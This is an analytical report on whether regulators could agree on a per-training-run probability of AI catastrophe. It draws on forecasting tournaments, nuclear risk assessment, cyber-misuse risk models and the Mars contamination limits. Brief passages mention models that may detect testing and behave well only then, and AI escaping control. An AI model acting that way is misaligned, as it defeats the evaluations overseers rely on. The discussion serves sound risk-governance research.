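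The institute scored the tournament's short-run questions that had been resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters saw about a 2 percent chance, and experts about a 9 percent chance, that an AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The experts did somewhat better on AI progress, but this is little reason to trust their higher estimates of the danger, because accuracy on short-run questions across the tournament had no clear relation to how high a forecaster put the long-run risks. The results lowered confidence in forecasters who had expected slow progress, but did little to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

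### Looking for the source of the disagreement

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 22 people in two camps. The concerned camp, all experts, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two camps looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind about the risk by 2100.

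Neither camp moved much towards the other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer to one of the best short-term cruxes would close about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty, on average across the possible answers. A surprising answer could close more. Still, states A and B could agree on the most informative question, wait until 2030 for the answer, and expect to be nearly as far apart as before. By then the approving body would have had to rule on dozens of training runs.

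The camps were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned 40 percent, that AI would badly harm humanity through a major fall in population, very low reported well-being or extinction. The gap was smaller partly because this question covered more kinds of harm than existential catastrophe. The definition also affected the gap in forecasts for this century. The concerned gave a median chance of 32 percent, and the sceptics 1 percent, that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. That is a ratio of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe.

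But timing also seems to matter. Many of the sceptics apparently doubt that AI will become so dangerous this century, or think people will have time to adapt, but do not believe AI is harmless. A government that expects the danger to come late could accept capability thresholds fairly easily, because these would not restrict its companies yet, though that does not help governments agree on the probability itself.

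None of these exercises was between governments with interests at stake. The participants had volunteered, had time, and in the tournament earned rewards for persuading one another. Delegations that had to defend a national position would probably change their estimates less. Still, the experiments rule out the hopeful idea that estimates differ widely only because informed people have not yet discussed the question properly.

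A narrow range of estimates is not, by itself, strong evidence that they are accurate, as Kauk's main experiment illustrates. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, about a fifth of the spread among the human researchers. Estimates from models released since March 2026 are even closer together, though the typical estimate has not moved. Longer reasoning barely changed it either. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. This might reflect some insight into their own abilities, but Kauk does not claim that it does.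 An approving body that consulted a few hundred models would get a figure with a small margin of error but very little evidence to support it.

### From a century to a training run

An approving body has to decide about a single run, and no survey or tournament described here asked about one. The usual way to bridge the gap is to assume that the risk is spread evenly. Take the panel's 5 percent by 2050 under rapid progress. If the hazard rate *h* is constant over the 24 years from 2026, then e⁻²⁴ʰ = 0.95, so *h* is about 0.2 percent a year. If the world carries out 20 frontier training runs a year (an assumed number) and each is equally dangerous, each carries a risk of about one in ten thousand. The same arithmetic turns the other estimates into these figures:

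| Estimate | Event | Risk per year | Risk per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | Extinction | 0.005% | 1 in 410,000 |
| AI experts in 2022: 3% by 2100 | Extinction | 0.04% | 1 in 51,000 |
| Panel experts in 2026, slow progress: 1% by 2050 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.04% | 1 in 48,000 |
| Panel experts in 2026, rapid progress: 5% by 2050 | A tenth of humanity dies | 0.2% | 1 in 9,400 |
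| Safety leaders in 2026: 25% by 2100 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 0.4% | 1 in 5,100 |
| Hubinger: 10% in ten years | Extinction | 1% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Williams: 70% in three years | Extinction | 33% | 1 in 50 |

With a limit of one in a thousand per run, every estimate except Williams's would lead to approval, including Hubinger's, although he thinks the companies are taking an unacceptable gamble. But that limit is loose. If each of the 20 runs a year carried a risk of exactly one in a thousand, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 would be 38 percent. With a limit of one in 20,000, three of the estimates would lead to approval and four to refusal. How much the experts' disagreement affects the decision therefore depends on the limit chosen.

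The assumption of a constant hazard does not fit what forecasters say. In the rapid scenario, the panel's medians imply about 0.2 percent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. In the slow scenario, the yearly risk more than doubles after 2030 and then falls again. The superforecasters of 2022 show the largest change. Spreading their 0.38 percent evenly gives one in 410,000 per run, but their figure for extinction by 2030 was one in a million for eight years, which works out at one in 160 million per run. Using the average for a run in 2026 would overstate what they believed almost four hundredfold. (The median forecaster for one date need not be the median forecaster for another, so these rates are only rough.)

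The assumption that all runs are equal is even weaker. Under it, a run that slightly improves an existing model would count the same as one that produces the first system able to automate AI research. The number 20 is also arbitrary. The panel's figure becomes one in 2,300 with five runs a year and one in 47,000 with a hundred. A developer could lower its estimated risk per run by dividing one large project into several smaller ones. Refusing the next run would also not remove the danger from the use or theft of existing models.

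A forecast for 2050 also includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. The panel's median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and some panellists expected governments to act after early disasters. A forecaster may therefore give a low probability of catastrophe because they expect somebody to stop the dangerous runs. If the approving body then cited that low figure as a reason to approve a dangerous run, its reasoning would be circular, because the figure was low only on the assumption that such runs would be stopped. Williams avoids this problem by assuming no regulation, but the resulting estimate is a poor guide to a world where the body exists.

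Suppose the panel is right about 5 percent, but all of the risk lies in one of the 480 runs before 2050, the one whose model escapes control. The average risk per run is still about one in ten thousand, so a body that used this average to judge each application against a limit of one in a thousand would approve all 480. To refuse the dangerous run, it would need an estimate based on the details of that run.

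## Whether risk modelling can produce a defensible number

To judge a particular training run, assessors would have to work out what the finished model might do and how that could lead to a catastrophe. Engineers face a similar task with accidents too rare to count. They use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break the accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. In the early 1970s no American power reactor had caused a disaster, but pumps and valves had failed often enough to give usable failure rates. If assessors could break down an AI catastrophe this way, states A and B could look for the step they disagree on and perhaps test it.

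### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators at first argued that physical barriers would contain any reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core could breach the barriers of a large reactor, so regulators had to argue instead that such accidents were very unlikely, which required numbers. Earlier estimates had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Hanauer, a technical adviser, wondered: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Sixty scientists under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, carried out the study with a budget that The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* put at three million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors.

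The study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward from something that goes wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree runs backward from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. If the faults must all occur together, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one fault is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate as long as they are small.

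Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pipe bursts once in a thousand reactor-years, and that emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if its power supply does. Each pump fails one time in a hundred and the power supply one time in ten thousand. The fault tree then gives 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0001, or a 1 in 5,000 chance that cooling fails. If the containment building fails to hold the radiation one time in ten, the event tree gives 0.001 × 0.0002 × 0.1, or one release in 50 million reactor-years. Nobody could observe a rate that low, but most of the numbers used to calculate it could come from maintenance records.

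The calculation assumes that the two pumps fail independently. If a tenth of pump failures have a cause that stops both pumps at once, such as a flood, the pumps fail together about one time in 900 instead of one in 10,000. The estimated probability of a release then rises almost sixfold, to one in 8.5 million.

In its press release, the NRC called the study a realistic assessment and said the risk from reactors was very low compared with other risks. Critics objected to those comparisons, incomplete data, faulty calculations and thin peer review. The NRC then commissioned a review from a group under H. W. Lewis, published as Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their margin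 of error. In January 1979 the NRC accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute figures uncritically in regulation or public policy. It also said it no longer regarded the estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents as reliable, a statement that the campaign group WISE International still quotes against the industry.

The study's defenders did not show that its estimates were precise. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis report with reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concludes that the study probably overstated the risk. It argues that if the study did understate the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four. *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, cites the same institute's view that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly", which is milder than the Lewis group's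 view.

The method survived because it was useful even when the total was wrong. The study had found that apparently minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island, two months after the NRC's statement, began with faults of this kind. Today the NRC combines calculated probabilities with qualitative engineering judgment. The totals can still change a lot when they are recalculated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. An accident was first calculated to be 13 times as likely at one plant as at the other, but only twice as likely after a recalculation.

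Even after decades of work on machines whose parts engineers understand, a change in the calculation could shift a comparison by a factor of six. People assessing AI risk have much less experience to draw on and understand the systems' parts much less well.

### From aspects of a system to a report card

A power grid consists of generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with separate jobs and test each one. A capable AI system may also fail in ways its designers never listed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Its framework, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, therefore does not start with components.

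Assessors begin with four groups of aspects of the system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. If a model is good at finding software flaws, knows how power stations work and has access to the internet, they consider what each aspect makes possible, alone and in combination. They also consider incompetence, since a clumsy system with access to a power station is dangerous too. Going through the aspects in order should reveal dangers that a list of familiar scenarios would miss.

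The assessors then trace pathways to harm, both forward from the model and backward from the harm. In one forward pathway, the model finds a flaw, a criminal uses the flaw to enter a control room, and part of the grid fails. If the assessors start instead from a blackout that lasts for weeks, they might notice that the attacker would also have to stop engineers from restoring the power, which requires a further capability.

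Each pathway gets a likelihood and a severity, in bands that span orders of magnitude. According to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the scale has ten levels, and severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. The suggested formula for likelihood is:

probability of harm = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

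Multiplying probabilities of 50, 2 and 5 percent, for instance, gives one in 2,000. The assessors record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates for all pathways into a report card.

Wide bands suit weak evidence, but they work badly with a pass-or-fail limit. If the assessors in this example put the chance of misuse at 5 percent instead of 2, the result becomes one in 800, which is above a limit of one in a thousand. Both results could easily fall in the same band. The written assumptions may be more useful to two governments than the report card, because State B could see that State A had assumed 2 percent and ask why.

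### Nine models of cyberattack

The research group SaferAI estimates every step with a number and a range. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied SaferAI's method to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and attack method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic or that AI would hardly affect.

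One scenario concerns gangs of about ten people who break into the web applications of small companies, steal and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first calculate the damage when AI gives the gangs no real help. They assume ten gangs, each making 200 attacks a year. They estimate that 6.4 percent of attacks succeed and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the yearly damage is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million. The 6.4 percent is a product of estimates for separate steps, such as getting in, gaining an administrator's powers and copying the data out. Data are poor even for this common crime. One security firm reported an average ransom payment of about $550,000 in early 2025, and another reported $2.73 million for 2024.

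To add the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used a measurable feature of an AI model, its results on two hacking benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 flaws from real software. The experts estimated how likely a gang would be to complete each step with an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. After a discussion led by superforecasters, they answered again.

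This scenario alone required each expert to make 50 such judgments per round. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five experts with different backgrounds.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor at random from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the yearly damage. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. For the ransomware gangs, 100,000 draws from the simulated experts gave these ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, with the most likely value in brackets:

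| Factor | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 4 to 58 (12) | 5 to 64 (18) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 71 to 588 (215) | 72 to 712 (250) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% to 15% (1.6%) | 1.3% to 18% (4.4%) |
| Total damage per year | $9 million to $1.7 billion ($103 million) | $30 million to $2.9 billion ($196 million) |

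The estimate of total damage with the AI of late 2025 spans a range of about 200-fold, even though police and insurers see this crime all the time. The central figure also depends on a technical choice that few ministers would notice. Multiplying the most likely values of an attack's nine uncertain steps gives a success rate of about 11 percent, but the most likely success rate for the whole attack, based on the same judgments, is 1.6 percent, because a low value at any one step pulls the whole product down.

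The human experts expected much larger increases in damage than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probabilities for individual steps differed by only 6 percent on average. The gap came mainly from quantities with no fixed upper limit, such as the number of gangs, for which the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about these quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One of them apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI.

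The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It lowered the expected damage in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the fall is spurious, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. The increases came sometimes from more attackers, sometimes from a higher success rate per attack, and sometimes from greater damage.

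Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and an approving body would have further reasons not to. The risk models overstate the damage by leaving out improvements in defence and the safeguards that stop criminals from using AI. They also leave out kinds of attack that nobody has tried yet, which makes the damage look too low. Above all, the ranges describe uncertainty about average yearly damage, not the chance of one enormous attack. Murray and colleagues say such rare losses would need separate modelling.

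The benchmarks also eventually stop being useful as models improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent in the autumn of 2025. Once a model solves them all, its score no longer distinguishes it from a far stronger one. This would be a problem for an approving body, which would mostly be judging models stronger than any before.

### When the errors move together

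The effect of shared errors is easiest to see in a simple chain. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, each with a best estimate of one in ten, so that the probability of the whole chain is State A's figure of one in a million. Suppose also that each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the shape of the uncertainty. It is commonly assumed to be lognormal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying and dividing by three are equal steps in opposite directions. On that scale, six independent errors combine to √6 times the size of one. The chain is then uncertain by a factor of 3^√6, or about 15, and the range runs from one in 15 million to one in 68,000. If all six estimates err in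 the same direction, the factor is 3⁶, or 729, and the range runs from one in 729 million to about one in 1,400.

The average over all the possibilities changes even more. If each factor-of-three range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, the average for the chain is about one in 260,000 when the errors are independent, but slightly above one in a thousand when they move together. A body that applied a limit of one in a thousand to the average would approve the run in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though the best estimate of each step is the same in both.

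For AI, the errors at different steps are probably correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at hiding it too. An assessor who underestimates the model at one step will therefore tend to underestimate it at the others. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models nonetheless treat their factors as independent, rarely with good reason. SaferAI partly addresses this by drawing all the factors in each simulation run from the same expert, so that a generally pessimistic expert stays pessimistic throughout.

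A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause. It is a diagram in which arrows link each factor to the factors that influence it, and a table gives each factor's probabilities for every combination of those influences. Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak at hacking, and an attack has six steps. A strong model completes each step 90 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent. The average success rate at each step is 50 percent, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would calculate 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. The network gives 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or about 27 percent, which is 17 times as high. If a test then showed that the model was strong, the network would raise the probability of success to 90 percent at every step and to 53 percent for the whole attack.

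SaferAI's attack models are also Bayesian networks, but simple ones that follow a single attack from start to finish. A separate proposal by Krystal Jackson and others uses a network to model the whole situation around a cyber threat, including the defenders' measures, and calculates whether the threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a pause or an audit. That is closer to what an approving body needs, but the number of probabilities required grows quickly. A factor with three yes-or-no influences needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024, nearly all of which would have to come from experts. Standard networks also cannot contain loops, so they are poor at modelling attackers who change tactics because defenders have responded to the last attack.

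### Misuse and loss of control

Most of these numbers concern people who misuse AI. SaferAI's nine models and the network for cyber thresholds deal with hackers. Murray and colleagues also describe estimates by Righetti and Halstead of how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would rise if AI let many more science undergraduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

Loss of control appears mainly in frameworks that assessors have yet to fill with tested numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues include it among the dangers their assessors should look for. Chin's method for mapping the causes of loss of control is qualitative. SaferAI designed its method to cover loss of control eventually, and its team has since been pursuing a more qualitative approach to it.

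The difference is understandable because security researchers have spent years cataloguing the steps of real cyberattacks, and attacks that criminals carry out without AI provide a baseline. Loss of control has neither, and the AI system itself might choose the route to catastrophe. If State B's estimate of one in ten comes mostly from a fear of losing control, even a perfect model of ransomware would give it little reason to change that estimate.

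### What testing can establish

Tests could replace some of the expert judgment, but they are limited as evidence in the same way as clean training runs. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

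Developers could not carry out three million training runs, but they could run three million test conversations with a finished model. Those conversations would have to be representative of the situations the model will meet in use, including attacks that no one has thought of yet. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that models may detect when they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, even a million trials without a failure would be little evidence of how it will behave when it does not detect one. Developers also cannot run these tests before a training run, because the model does not exist yet.

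Breaking a risk into steps can greatly reduce the number of trials needed to estimate it. Suppose two independent safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, so that both fail together one time in a million. Testers can check each with about 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in all, instead of three million for the pair. This saving is the main attraction of fault trees, but it depends entirely on the safeguards being independent. If one attack in 100,000 defeats both at once, 6,000 separate trials will almost certainly miss it, and the true failure rate will be more than ten times the calculated one. Testers could discover the problem only by running hundreds of thousands of trials on the two safeguards together.

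The same arithmetic limits safety cases that assign a probability to each claim. If a case rests on ten independent claims and a developer is 99 percent certain of each, the developer can be only about 90 percent certain of the conclusion. To reach 99.9 percent, the developer would need to be 99.99 percent certain of every claim.

### When the risk model is wrong

All these ranges assume that the diagram itself is right. In a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

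P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a risk model puts the probability of catastrophe from a training run at one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model contains a serious mistake, such as a missing pathway. If the risk would be one in a hundred in that case, the possibility of a mistake contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, to the total risk. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, so a developer who refined the calculation to one in a billion would leave the total almost unchanged.

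Experts make such mistakes even with well-tested physics. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about six megatons. They got fifteen because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not take part in the reaction. For AI, a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake would be remarkably low.

State A could reasonably reply that even if the model is flawed, the risk is one in 100,000 rather than one in a hundred, so the total barely rises above one in a million. But the figure of one in 100,000 cannot come from the risk model, because it applies only if the model is wrong. A and B would again be comparing judgments. A second argument that shares no assumptions with the first would help more. If each argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only one in 10,000.

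Other industries avoid relying on the calculation alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. In all five, operators must meet some fixed requirements whatever the calculated probability. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but concede that developers can guarantee very little about systems whose inner workings emerge from training, and they call for research into AI designs that allow proofs of safety. Until such designs exist, the case that an AI system is safe has to rely more on a calculated probability than the case for a reactor does, because a reactor also has physical barriers of concrete and steel.

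### What a workshop of 22 experts left open

Jackson and colleagues drew their list of open problems largely from a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The experts had not agreed on which kind of diagram suits which risk, and two groups that model the same danger with different diagrams may be unable to compare their results. Adding detail can make a model more realistic, but it also adds parameters for which there are no data. Going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairwise relationships to estimate from ten to 45.

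The most serious problem for a numerical criterion is that a risk model includes only the scenarios somebody chose to include, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound is useful for deciding which safeguard to build first. It can also justify refusing a training run if the included scenarios alone exceed the limit, but it can't justify approving one, because the missing scenarios might take the total over the limit. Approval needs an upper bound, and the experts had no accepted way to tell when a set of scenarios was complete enough to give one.

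Researchers had not settled how to validate these models either. Insurers can check a flood model against real floods, but AI risk models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, a randomised trial can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and modellers can compare the result with the number they had assumed for that step. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the final estimate. These checks can expose a bad model, but a model could pass all of them and still omit the pathway by which a catastrophe would happen.

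As criminals adopt AI, it becomes harder to establish a baseline of what they would have achieved without it. Experts who understand both AI and a field such as biology are also scarce. AI models could play the experts instead, but the assessment would then rely partly on the kind of system being assessed.

The workshop's most practical idea was to build several risk models on different assumptions and compare them. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten and still rank three safeguards in the same order, and a government choosing between safeguards could act on that ranking. The comparison would be less useful to an approving body with a fixed risk limit, which needs to know how large the risk is as well as which safeguard reduces it most.

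### Estimating the steps or the total

A more basic objection is that the steps may be unnecessary. Assessors could show experts the AI model, explain what it can do and ask directly how much damage they expect, much as surveys ask directly about extinction. Critics of SaferAI's approach think this would give better estimates, because experts would allow for effects that simple multiplication leaves out. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, victims spend more on defence as losses mount, and a government might intervene before the damage became extreme. The critics add that multiplying attackers by attacks by success rates contributes much less knowledge than the diagrams did in the nuclear case, which drew on how a reactor works.

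SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier. Experts who estimate a total may each picture a different attack, and then nobody can tell whether they disagree about the risk or about the question. Several studies from 1988 to 1996 found that people gave better estimates when they broke the problem into steps, though none of the studies concerned AI. Working in steps also shows where the risk comes from. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their success rate, total damage rises eightfold, and the success rate accounts for two thirds of that rise on a logarithmic scale.

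SaferAI's researchers also report that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critics see this as a weakness. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and whoever drew the diagram has settled that disagreement without asking them. This is the more important point for a treaty, because States A and B might accept the same six probabilities and then discover that State A's scientists had chosen the diagram.

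The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested which approach is more accurate, and they hope to use both. Comparing the two would be informative even without a catastrophe to check them against. Suppose the probabilities of the steps multiply to one in a million, but the same experts say one in a thousand when asked for the total. The experts then believe in some danger that is missing from the diagram, and the assessors can ask them to name it.

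## Earlier attempts to agree on probabilities that could not be measured

Governments have needed probabilities like these before, sometimes with almost no past events to base them on. In the 1960s an international committee set a limit on the chance that spacecraft would contaminate Mars, although nobody knew whether a microbe from Earth could live there. In the 1980s the American nuclear regulator and the power industry each estimated how often strong earthquakes would shake reactors in a region where such earthquakes are rare. The Mars limit is the closer precedent for an approving body because it applied to rival states.

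### The limit for Mars

Members of the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body founded in 1958, worried that microbes from Earth might multiply on Mars and leave scientists unable to tell whether the planet had life of its own. In 1964 COSPAR accepted two limits. A spacecraft meant to land on a planet or enter its atmosphere should have less than a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying a single living microbe. An unsterilised craft meant only to fly past or orbit should have at most a three-in-100,000 chance of hitting the planet by accident.

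COSPAR also adopted an overall limit of one in a thousand on the chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration", the years in which scientists expected to search for life. At one point this period was the 20 years from 1968 to 1988. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) attributes the limit to a 1969 decision, while Hall, in *Planetary Quarantine*, dates it to 1964. COSPAR had settled the event, the number and the period, but not whose estimates would count.

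The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012) notes that the historical literature does not record why COSPAR chose one in 10,000. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who helped choose the figure, described the process in *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967). A study group met in Florence in May 1964. Each member present gave a best estimate for every factor in a formula, and the group calculated the result and discussed it until they agreed on a figure. The only Soviet member was ill and missed the meeting, so Western scientists supplied all the estimates behind a limit that applied to both superpowers.

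### The Coleman-Sagan formula

Sagan had developed the formula with Sidney Coleman, a physicist. In the National Research Council's version, the chance of contamination is a product of six factors:

P(contamination) = N × R × P(survival) × P(impact) × P(release) × P(growth)

N is the number of microbes on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that survives it. The other factors are the chances that a microbe survives the journey, that the craft hits the surface, that the microbe gets out of the craft, and that it then grows. Engineers could estimate N and R by taking swabs and heating samples, and could calculate the chance of impact from the trajectory. The chance of growth depended on conditions on Mars that nobody had measured.

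With the limit fixed, the unmeasured chance of growth largely decided how clean a spacecraft had to be. Suppose a lander carries 300,000 microbes, and one in a hundred would survive the trip and escape. If the chance of growth is one in a million, the chance of contamination is 300,000 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 0.3 percent. That is thirty times a limit of one in 10,000, so engineers have to sterilise the lander. If the chance of growth is one in ten billion, the chance of contamination is three in ten million, and they can leave the lander as it is.

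### American allocations and Soviet silence

COSPAR's scheme gave each spacefaring nation a fraction of the one-in-a-thousand limit, and NASA divided its share among its missions. Hall, who worked at NASA, lists allocations of 4.5 in 100,000 for Mariner 4, which flew past Mars in 1965, and one in 10,000 for each of the two Viking missions launched in 1975. To divide the limit, NASA needed a forecast of how many missions there would be. Sagan and Coleman had assumed 60 landers and 30 other craft.

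Hall wrote that the Soviet Union also aimed to meet COSPAR's objectives, but American scientists could not check. According to the National Academies, the international council of scientific unions to which COSPAR belonged had declared in 1961 that countries should supply the information needed to evaluate possible contamination. In *Planetary Contamination II*, Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967) were still calling for details of how Soviet engineers had sterilised the probes Zond 2 and Venus 3.

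Venus 3 reportedly hit Venus in 1966. The Soviet Union said it had sterilised the landing capsule but gave no figures. In *Estimation of Planetary Contamination Probabilities*, Schalkowsky (1966) tried to work out for NASA whether the flight had broken the limit. If the unsterilised main craft had also entered the atmosphere, he put the chance of contamination at 1.5 in 1,000, enough to use up the allowance for a programme of 100 missions. If only the capsule had entered, he put the chance at 5 in 100,000, but a hundred such flights would still have reached five times the limit.

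Both results assumed a one-in-ten chance that microbes would grow, a figure that Schalkowsky admitted had little basis. If he had assumed one in a thousand, his higher estimate would have dropped to 1.5 in 100,000, well below the limit. The accusation that the Soviet Union had broken the agreement therefore depended on a guess about the atmosphere of Venus as well as on what its engineers had done.

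Murray, Davies and Eckman argued that American restraint could not reduce the chance of contamination below the level Soviet flights had already created. They wanted the United States to set its contribution to that risk as a fraction of the Soviet one, and to relax its rules if the Soviets supplied no more information. Sagan and colleagues had grave reservations about this proposal and held that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who wanted looser standards. A company that expects a competitor to train an equally dangerous model can make much the same argument as Murray, Davies and Eckman.

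### Ten orders of magnitude

Estimates of the chance that microbes from Earth would grow on Mars kept changing. Schalkowsky and others described one in a thousand as a conservative value, and Hall reports that American advisers recommended one in 10,000 in 1970. For Viking, NASA used one in a million, according to the National Academies. A review committee's best estimate was about a thousand times lower than NASA's value, and its extreme upper limit was a hundred times higher. NASA's choice meant heating the whole lander to sterilize it.

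Viking then found strong oxidants in the soil, and in 1978 another committee gave separate values for three parts of the planet:

| Estimate for Mars | Chance that a microbe would grow |
|---|---|
| Early "conservative" value | 1 in 1,000 |
| Advice to NASA, 1970 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value for the Viking missions | 1 in 1 million |
| 1978 committee, polar ice caps | below 1 in 10 million |
| 1978 committee, below the surface elsewhere | below 1 in 100 million |
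| 1978 committee, at or near the surface elsewhere | below 1 in 10 billion |

The National Research Council found a spread of ten orders of magnitude when it included other estimates from 1964 to 1978. The 1978 committee gave its figures "reluctantly", and only because NASA needed a number to decide how thoroughly to clean its spacecraft, but no Mars mission used them.

The fall in the estimates was partly progress, because Viking measured conditions that earlier scientists could only guess at. But to make those measurements, NASA had to land on the planet it was trying not to contaminate. It could do this fairly safely because heating the lander kills microbes whether or not Mars is habitable. Sterilisation cut the number of spores on a lander's surface from at most 300,000 to about 30, which engineers could establish on Earth.

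The formula also wrongly treated every microbe as an independent trial, as Harrison and North (1973) objected in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*. Scientists were mostly unsure about Mars, and that uncertainty was common to all the microbes. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that Mars is so hospitable that any microbe would grow there, and that otherwise none would. The chance of contamination is then one in 10,000 whether one microbe is released or a thousand. For a thousand microbes, the formula multiplies that chance by a thousand and gives one in ten.

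Harrison and North proposed a more detailed model in which experts would first estimate things like where the craft would land and whether there was liquid water, which would help those who disagreed find out why. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* used a more detailed method and estimated the chance of contamination at six in a million for each Viking lander, well within the allocation.

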